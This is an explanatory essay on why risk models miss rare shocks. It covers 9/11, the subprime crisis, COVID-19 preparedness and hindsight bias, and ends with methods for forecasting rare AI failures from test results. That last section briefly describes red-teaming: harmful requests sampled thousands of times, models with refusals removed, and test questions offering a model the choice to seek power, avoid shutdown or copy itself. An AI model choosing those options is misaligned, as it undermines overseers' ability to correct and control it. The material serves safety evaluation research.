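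Some officials had noticed the weakness. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and later told the Inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the method did not properly capture how one risk can set off another. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the office lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

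The delay was politically easy. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, a minister who serves for three years has a 91% chance of leaving office before one arrives, while the money to prepare must come from this year's budget. Many people in Britain and abroad also believed that the country was already among the best prepared, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) called "dangerously mistaken". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials had never properly tested it. For years the risk assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS, but the Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one, and doubts that it existed.

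A better scenario would have helped but would not have been enough. In January 2013 the German government sent parliament a risk analysis in which a SARS-like coronavirus arrives from Asia and kills about 7.5 million people in Germany over three years. Germany still ran short of masks in the spring of 2020.

### The Inquiry's findings up to 2026

Hallett recommends that officials stop relying on single worst cases, plan for a range of scenarios, and give less weight to likelihood, which they can rarely estimate well. The 2022 risk assessment already has a more general pandemic scenario. The advice on likelihood is harder to follow, because a government cannot prepare for every possible disaster. Hallett partly recognises this, since she agreed with two expert witnesses to the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

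The Inquiry had published five more reports by October 2026. The second report, on political decisions, came out in November 2025. Hallett concluded that all four UK governments had done too little, too late, and cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate assumes that people would have complied just as readily a week earlier. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation later wrote to the Inquiry about how the report presented modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

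The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2026 reports show how little slack there was. Its *We coped, but only just* (2026) found that healthcare "came close to collapse". Reports on vaccines and buying equipment followed in April and July. The sixth report, in October, found that social care had been an "afterthought" when the pandemic began, and that Hancock's claim to have thrown a protective ring around care homes was unfounded (Marsden, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*, 2026).

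### The Global Health Security Index

Some apparently solid evidence supported the belief that Britain was well prepared. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the publishers warned that no country was fully prepared.

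By the end of 2020, the two top-ranked countries had each reported more than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had reported about five per million, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, fewer than one. But some high-ranking countries also kept deaths very low, including Thailand and South Korea, both in the top ten.

Raw death counts also make the index look less accurate than it was. Rich countries score well, but they have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill, and they record deaths more completely. In 2023, a study in *BMJ Global Health* by Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The United States remained a striking exception. The most likely explanation is that the index measured resources such as laboratories, laws and written plans, but could not measure whether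 leaders would use them in time.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Poor countries faced a different problem, which was finding money quickly once an outbreak began. In 2017 the World Bank sold investors $320 million of pandemic bonds, a type of catastrophe bond, and arranged another $105 million of similar cover through swaps. The bonds paid high interest, about 11 percentage points above the benchmark rate on the riskier class. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries.

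For a coronavirus, the riskier class paid out only if all of these held:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak;
- it had killed at least 250 people in the countries covered;
- at least 20 of them had died in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing at a sufficient rate.

China had reported more than 250 deaths by the beginning of February 2020, but the 12-week period did not end until late March. The firm that did the calculation then found that cases in the countries covered were not yet growing fast enough. The bonds paid out in mid-April, when reported deaths worldwide were well above 100,000. The World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

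The bonds' payout conditions suited investors, who wanted a trigger that nobody could manipulate and that a small outbreak would not set off. But they were a poor fit for stopping a disease whose cases can double within days, because money is most useful before the deaths required for a payout have occurred. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020 without triggering the bonds, because too few people died in any other country.

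### The last week of January 2020

Governments had the same choice between acting early and waiting for proof. On 26 January 2020, when WHO had confirmed about 2,000 cases and 56 deaths, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, advised restricting travel and contact at once. Their note is barely more than a page long and contains no forecast. It argues that ignorance about the virus was itself a reason to act, because the errors in the early figures mostly ran one way:

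- Past epidemics would understate the speed of spread, since people now travel more.
- Early estimates of how many people each case infects would be too low, because a few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections and a small sample will probably miss them.
- The death rate would look too low, because people die weeks after they test positive.

They also pointed out that nobody knew whether people without symptoms could spread the disease. If they could, temperature checks at airports would not work. Restricting movement would help whatever the answers turned out to be. It would do limited harm, whereas failing to contain some outbreak, sooner or later, would do unlimited harm. They presented this as an application of a general precautionary principle.

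Official statements that week were calmer. On 22 January British officials raised the risk to the public from "very low" to "low", and the American public health agency also called the immediate risk to the public low. WHO, whose emergency committee was divided, did not declare an international emergency on 23 January, although it rated the global risk as high. It declared one on 30 January but advised against travel restrictions. Independent experts were also cautious. Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), published on 23 January under the heading "Concern Is Warranted, Panic Is Not", stressed how much about the virus was still unknown.

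"Low" was probably an accurate description of a Briton's chance of catching the virus that week, but it did not indicate what might happen by April. Norman and colleagues addressed that second question, which was the right one because a decision about travel depended on it.

They were wrong about some things. The early death rate was also biased upwards, because doctors missed mild cases. Those 56 deaths among some 2,000 cases make 2.8%, while later estimates put the share of infected people who died at roughly 1%. Norman and colleagues dismissed contact tracing because they thought mass infection would soon overwhelm it. That happened in Britain, but South Korea used contact tracing effectively. Their argument would also have justified closing borders against the swine flu of 2009, which officially killed 457 people in Britain. A government that follows such advice must accept many false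 alarms, which Hallett warns are expensive and make people less willing to believe the next alarm. The note gives no rule for when to lift the restrictions, so nobody can use it to work out how expensive a false alarm would be.

### Why Taleb denies that it was a black swan

Several witnesses and government departments told the Inquiry that COVID-19 had been a black swan, too improbable for anyone to plan for. Taleb had already rejected this view in a March 2020 essay with the investor Mark Spitznagel. They wrote that *The Black Swan* had presented a global pandemic as a white swan, something bound to happen eventually, and that people were calling COVID-19 a black swan to excuse their failure to plan. Yaneer Bar-Yam, who wrote the January note with Taleb and Norman, also called the pandemic predictable in an interview with The Currency.

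Hallett also concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and its relative MERS, which caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. An expert witness, Jimmy Whitworth, called it "a reasonable bet" before 2020. Taleb defines a black swan as an event outside regular expectations, so this pandemic was not one for officials who had put a pandemic at the top of their list for fifteen years. They could not have known the year or the virus, but they could have built up a testing system without knowing either.

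The black swan label fits the response to COVID-19 better than the disease itself. Hallett describes the legal stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020 as "hitherto unimaginable". British planners had assumed that they could not stop a pandemic, so they had never worked out how much harm closing schools and businesses would do.

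## What the three shocks prove about risk models, and what they do not

A thin tail is only one of the four ways to miss a shock, and in the table it is clearly at fault only in the subprime crisis. A huge loss is therefore not enough to show that a model gave extreme losses too little probability, although people who blame risk models for all three disasters usually argue that way.

| | 11 September | Subprime crisis | COVID-19 |
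|---|---|---|---|
| Tail too thin | No: insurers had no curve for terrorism at all | Yes: bell curves for trading losses, and a copula that made mass defaults too rare | No: the worst case for influenza exceeded the actual British toll |
| Scenario missing | Yes: one attack causing claims on many kinds of policy at once | Partly: many banks selling the same assets together | Yes: a disease as widespread as influenza that tracing could slow |
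| Scenario given too little weight | Yes: aviation analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely | Yes: Lehman gave its "meltdown" 5% | Yes: the scenario for other new diseases had about 200 deaths |
| Foreseen, but nobody acted | Partly: officials had rehearsed an attack by aircraft and left the problem unsolved | Partly: some economists warned, years early | Yes: officials never properly tested the pandemic plan |

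Investigators found most of this evidence after the event, when they already knew what to look for.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes a test for it. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups read an extra sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, and for three of those groups it was false.

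Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings had the same effect, raising the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome looked more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, but students who read of a Gurkha victory did not. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the ending and asked them to answer as if they had never heard it, and they overestimated how much they would have known.

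Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication register entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success in 2021 with 890 people and failures in 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of 60.7% in hindsight and 49.5% in foresight. It also found that people who first gave estimates in hindsight lowered them by about ten points when asked to set that hindsight aside, so they could correct for much of the bias.

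The hindsight effect is probably real, but it is too small to explain every model's apparent failure. In Fischhoff's data, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it on average, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. The 5% that Lehman gave its meltdown scenario would then look like 9% afterwards, or at most 16%. Hindsight can make a defensible 5% look careless, but it can't account for the gap between a bell curve that predicts one 25-standard-deviation day in 10¹³⁵ years and a month that had several.

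### The alarms that people forget

People also remember a feared event better if it happened. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that officials feared was a descendant of the 1918 virus. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The government stopped the campaign in December after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

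Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) give the example of swine flu in Britain in 2009, when modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths and 457 people died. Britain spent about £1.2 billion preparing for and responding to that pandemic. They also cite a forecast of up to 150,000 deaths from foot-and-mouth disease, but the study they refer to is about BSE, or "mad cow disease". Its estimates ranged from 50 to 150,000 deaths, and fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning a response.

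Forgotten alarms can reverse what a disaster says about a model. Suppose one model gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and the event happens. The outcome was ten times as likely under the 10% model, so the evidence favours that model by ten to one. Now suppose that each model had given the same odds to 30 separate events, and only this one happened. The chance of exactly one event in 30 is

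1% model: 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.224

10% model: 30 × 0.10 × 0.90²⁹ ≈ 0.141

The evidence now favours the 1% model by about 1.6 to one. With three disasters instead of one, it favours the 10% model unless the full list has more than about 75 events. It is hard to say how long the list should be for 2001 to 2020, because that depends on whether every plot and every new virus counts as a separate danger.

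The choice of starting date can mislead in a similar way. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the geophysicist Jeffrey Love describes the magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921, which statistical models class as 500-year events. A second storm is unremarkable, because the chance of at least one more in the 163 years from 1859 to 2022 is about 28%. The chance of two or more storms in that period is only about 4%, which seems to discredit the models, but this calculation includes the 1859 storm, and people start counting in 1859 because of that storm.

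Because we pick out shocks after they happen, a model that gives each danger a 1% chance can look worse than it is. This selection does little to explain the failure of a model that gives each danger a chance of one in a billion, because the chance of even one disaster among 30 such dangers would be only about 3 in 100 million.

### Whether an event happens and how large it is

Counting hits and false alarms treats every danger as a yes-or-no question, although the damage depends on how large the event is. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, distinguish predictions that are either right or wrong from exposures, where the gain or loss varies with the size of the event.

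Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the difference with a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. This makes sense if, to use invented numbers, there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, because the expected change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3%. Taleb also compares a bet on an economic "collapse" to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness costs to treat.

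In mathematical terms, let P(x) be the chance that a loss exceeds x. The contribution that losses above some threshold K make to the expected loss is

K · P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is what these losses would contribute if each equaled the threshold, and the integral adds the excess. On a bell curve with a high threshold, the excess is small compared with the first term. For a power law with an exponent of 1.4, as in Clauset and Woodard's fit to terrorist attacks, the excess is two and a half times the first term.

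Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about whether skill at yes-or-no questions helps with extreme events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that their tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts and used questions about events with chances between about 10% and 90%. They illustrate the advantage of "superforecasters", the best performers, with curves loosely based on tournament results. On these curves, superforecasters who catch half of the events that happen also raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of events, the rates rise to 90% and 96%, so the advantage nearly vanishes for a planner who must catch almost every event. They also concede that nobody had tested superforecasters on tail events, and that the superforecasters' advantage probably shrinks as events become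 rarer.

Their better argument is that precaution also depends on probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every frightening scenario, so it has to judge which ones are likely enough to matter. They ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that being good at predicting whether an event happens provides no information about the expected damage. Disasters can become rarer but so much larger that the expected damage rises. They also showed that small errors in a probability can become enormous errors in size. Under a power law with exponent α, the size that events exceed with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/α). If a forecaster's probability is twice the true one, the size calculated from it is wrong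 by a factor of 1.26 when α is 3, which is typical of share prices, and by a factor of three when α is 0.62, which Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics.

The probability of an event above a threshold gives some information about the expected damage from such events, which is that probability multiplied by their average size. If the probability rises tenfold and the average size stays the same, the expected damage also rises tenfold, and a president should want to know that. But the average size has to be estimated separately, and a good record in forecasting tournaments does not provide it.

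### The quarrel over COVID-19 forecasts

In June 2020, two forecasters arranged for Taleb and the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis to publish opposing essays on COVID-19 forecasting. Both thought it had failed, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). Ioannidis believed policymakers needed forecasts and had received bad ones. Taleb objected to basing any decision on a single predicted number.

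Ioannidis and colleagues listed large forecasting errors. New York's governor had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus on 10 April, when that number was rising more slowly. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The researchers blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, secrecy and groupthink, and thought some of these faults could be fixed. They accepted drastic precautions at the start of an outbreak but wanted governments to drop extreme forecasts once scientists had measured how deadly the disease was.

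Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) answered in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true. Taleb and his colleagues put the tail exponent for epidemics below 1, so they considered the average of past tolls useless as a forecast. Epidemics also grow exponentially, so errors in the growth rate do not cancel out. Suppose 100 cases grow continuously for 60 days. At 10% a day they become about 40,000, at 5% about 2,000 and at 15% about 810,000. The average of the low and high results is about 406,000, ten times the result for the middle rate. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate should therefore expect far more cases than the best guess of that rate implies.

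Ioannidis and colleagues added that a forecast can turn out wrong because it frightens people into staying at home. This weakens the evidence from New York, where people were already staying at home. They also wrote too early to judge the pandemic as a whole. They counted about 410,000 deaths worldwide, and the official toll later passed 7 million, although they had allowed that millions might die in a later wave.

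The two sides also argued about the 72 epidemics behind Cirillo and Taleb's power law. Ioannidis and colleagues called the list badly biased because it leaves out countless smaller outbreaks. Taleb and his co-authors replied that extreme value theory is designed for studying the largest events. They are right that outbreaks with a handful of deaths do not affect the shape of the tail. But in January 2020 governments also needed to know how likely a new outbreak was to become a major epidemic, and the small outbreaks matter a great deal for estimating that.

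Later studies of American forecasts give each side some support. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so less than half the time while three of the big waves were growing. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. But *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* judged the best models quite accurate, although the uncertainty estimates from 16 of the 22 models it tested were wrong, mostly because they were too low.

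The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the two essays in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and partly agreed with Taleb, writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". That is fair for forecasts of a pandemic's final toll, but a hospital still has to choose a single number when it decides how many nurses it needs next week.

### When the model itself may be wrong

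Very small probabilities have another weakness, which is model error, the possibility that the model producing a probability is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in a formula. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in a safety report is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The report provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

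P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Model error matters most for tiny probabilities. If the report had given a chance of 10%, the same allowance for error would have left it at about 10%.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, which put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it relied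 partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the accelerator had been running for five years.

Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real. The formula is also hard to apply because, as Ord and colleagues accept, people have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A). If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. The formula is a good reason to distrust a tiny figure, but it does not provide a reliable replacement. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because all of them would have to fail. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, offered three.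 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even with several independent arguments, it is hard to see how humans could justify a figure that low.

The formula works better in finance, because there is a known alternative to the bell curve. Suppose an analyst in 2007 had given the bell curve a 99.9% chance of being right and a 0.1% chance to a power law under which a 25-standard-deviation loss occurs once in 430,000 trading days. That analyst should have expected such a loss about once in 1.7 million years, rather than once in 10¹³⁵ years, as the bell curve alone implies. An analyst who thought the two curves equally likely should have expected one about every 3,400 years.

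### How far each case supports the charge

The case against standard risk models is strongest for the banks' trading models and the rating agencies' software. Their errors were too large for hindsight or forgotten warnings to explain.

For house prices, however, an existing model might have been enough. Löffler's simple bell-curve model came close to the actual fall when he used a longer record. He chose that record after the crash, so his result shows only that a careful analyst could have seen the danger. Stulz (2023), in *Crisis Risk and Risk Management*, makes a broader case for better data. Any one country has too few crises to study, so economists have pooled records from many countries. They found that a financial crisis is much more likely within two to four years when credit and asset prices have both grown quickly, but that neither raises the chance much by itself. Much of this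 research came after 2008, too late to help a bank in 2005. Stulz also warns that a model fitted to past crises probably still understates the risk.

The attacks of 11 September support the complaint that risk models leave some risks out. Insurers had no model of terrorism losses whose tail they could have made fatter, and statistical estimates of the likelihood of such an attack vary too much to have given them a reliable price. They could still have estimated what one very large attack would cost them and limited their cover accordingly, which requires a scenario but no probability.

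COVID-19 supports the charge least. Stulz considers the pandemic close to a black swan because pandemics had been extremely rare, but that is hard to reconcile with the 3% annual probability in the British health secretary's briefing. British officials lacked a plan for a disease other than influenza, and a higher probability estimate would not have produced one.

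## Predicting rare AI failures from test results

There have been too few pandemics and financial crises to estimate their frequency well. Much better data is available on some AI failures, because a company can test a model on thousands of queries before releasing it, and people will then use the same model billions of times. The company is like a motor insurer, which cannot tell which drivers will crash but can estimate how many will. However, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

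### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries contains no failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

If people then use the model a billion times a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. ChatGPT alone reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

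A test without failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate p at which n independent trials would all succeed only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300,000 failures a day in a system used a billion times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million successes in a row, and somebody has to check every answer.

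Asking each question once also misses failures, because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently each time. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

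Another AI model judged these answers and may have wrongly flagged some harmless ones. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests will seem to produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, even if every answer is harmless.

### Extrapolating from the queries that came closest

The chance that a given query makes a model show a specified unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. Even when nothing goes wrong in a test, some queries come closer to a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used those near misses to forecast what would happen with many more queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method has five steps:

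1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive after release.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, this takes a single calculation, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Otherwise, testers must sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
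4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line here.
5. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, with n the number of queries after release. The score there is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints b with the opposite sign, apparently a slip.)

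Converting that score back into a probability gives Q(n), the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries:

−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−1/|a|), where c = e^(b/a).

As an invented example, suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous has 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 halves the exponent. If the other eight scores lie on the same line, each further tenfold increase in queries halves it again. The forecast for the most dangerous query is then 10⁻² (1%) among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ (10%) among 100,000.

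Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer or that answer's key word. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that define the model's job.

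They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts each method's average error into a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
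| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a threshold | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above a threshold | 11 | 13,000 |

Many of the probabilities were so small that an error factor of 50 hardly matters. The forecast and actual values for the highest elicitation probability differed by less than two percentage points on average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. The method was also less likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

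A more realistic test counted any answer that contained the key information, in any wording. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, though this test used one model and 10,000 queries. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have a more than one-half probability of producing such an answer.

All these forecasts covered at most about a thousand times more queries than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked it. The formula also assumes that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so a large enough set of queries will include one that elicits the behaviour almost every time. This assumption matters more when the line is extended that far. In the invented example, the forecast for a billion queries is 87%. If some safeguard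 keeps every query's elicitation probability below 1%, the formula will eventually overestimate the danger badly.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this method's errors mathematically. With ten scores and any realistic ratio of test size to deployment size, the method tends to somewhat overestimate how bad the worst case will be, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate the worst case when failures come from a rare kind of query that the test happens to miss.

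One of their experiments used a computer game in which a program must avoid traps as it moves across a grid. About 0.15% of the grids had dense traps. A test of 100 grids has an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the easy grids gives no information about the hard ones. Reich and Porter made the same objection to the terrorism estimates.

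Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. Their first attempts often made models predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any training step that would raise the risk on a query. When they used this method to train a small language model to keep a password secret, the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a simple correction to the forecasts each reduced it by a factor of less than 20. In the grid game, the new training did better than ordinary training only after they added the same correction to both.

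The training data contained the same rare kinds of attack and trap as the final tests, but with different passwords and grids. The experiments therefore show that a developer who knows about a rare kind of failure can make it more predictable. They are little help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Learning from versions that fail more often

Another approach is to study a version of the model in which the failure is common. Angell and colleagues made less safe versions of their models by adjusting the models' internal activity, and collected answers from those. They then corrected for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x):

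estimated failure rate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary testing needs.

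The weakness is that the original model may fail in ways that the altered one rarely does. The sample will probably miss these failures, and the estimate will then be far too low even though it looks steady. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to reduce this danger by retraining the altered model to produce the event more often while staying close to the original. They tested the approach on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the setting where results were easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. But they chose events whose true probability they could calculate, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and they accept that their checks cannot rule out that the event could also occur in a way they did not see.

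Pernice and Aranguri instead blend the original model's next-token predictions with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. As the original's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the rate at which the blend complies with harmful requests falls roughly in a straight line. If a blend with 50% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 60% complies 1% of the time, extending the line to 100% gives a rate of one in a million for the original model.

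On Qwen 3 4B, a small model, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary testing to separate requests the model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts. This does not show that the estimated rates were accurate. The straight line is only an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without a second model. Their program starts many answers at once and periodically copies those that seem to be heading for failure, while dropping some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 half-written answers look dangerous. The program replaces them with 50 copies that share their original weight of 2%, so each copy counts for 0.04%. If five of the copies end in failure, they add 0.2% to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is right on average even if the program is bad at spotting dangerous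 beginnings, though it then varies more from run to run.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a tiny model that writes children's stories, treating hard-to-read writing as the unwanted behaviour. Their program repeatedly rewrote the end of a story from a random point and favoured versions that scored higher for difficulty. According to the paper's plain-language summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events that occur once in a hundred trillion.

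That probability has no independent check. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly their own size. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, and it never found any rarer than about one in 100,000. Their own method competes with this one, but the result is still a good reason to treat the smallest figures as rough.

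### What average scores hide

The rule of 3/n assumes that trials are independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) found that AI mistakes are far from independent. They wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, made four versions of each, and gave every version to each of 18 models six times. They then calculated how often a model would get a whole task right, meaning four correct answers to each of the four versions, or 16 in a row. The last column below shows what that figure would be if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

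| Model | Single answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Average scores understate the differences between the models. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind when every answer has to be right. All four models still do better than they would if their mistakes were independent, because the mistakes are concentrated on the same questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Asking such a question again doesn't help the user, and a tester learns little about hard questions by repeating easy ones.

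The scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 91% of these questions correctly in a single attempt.

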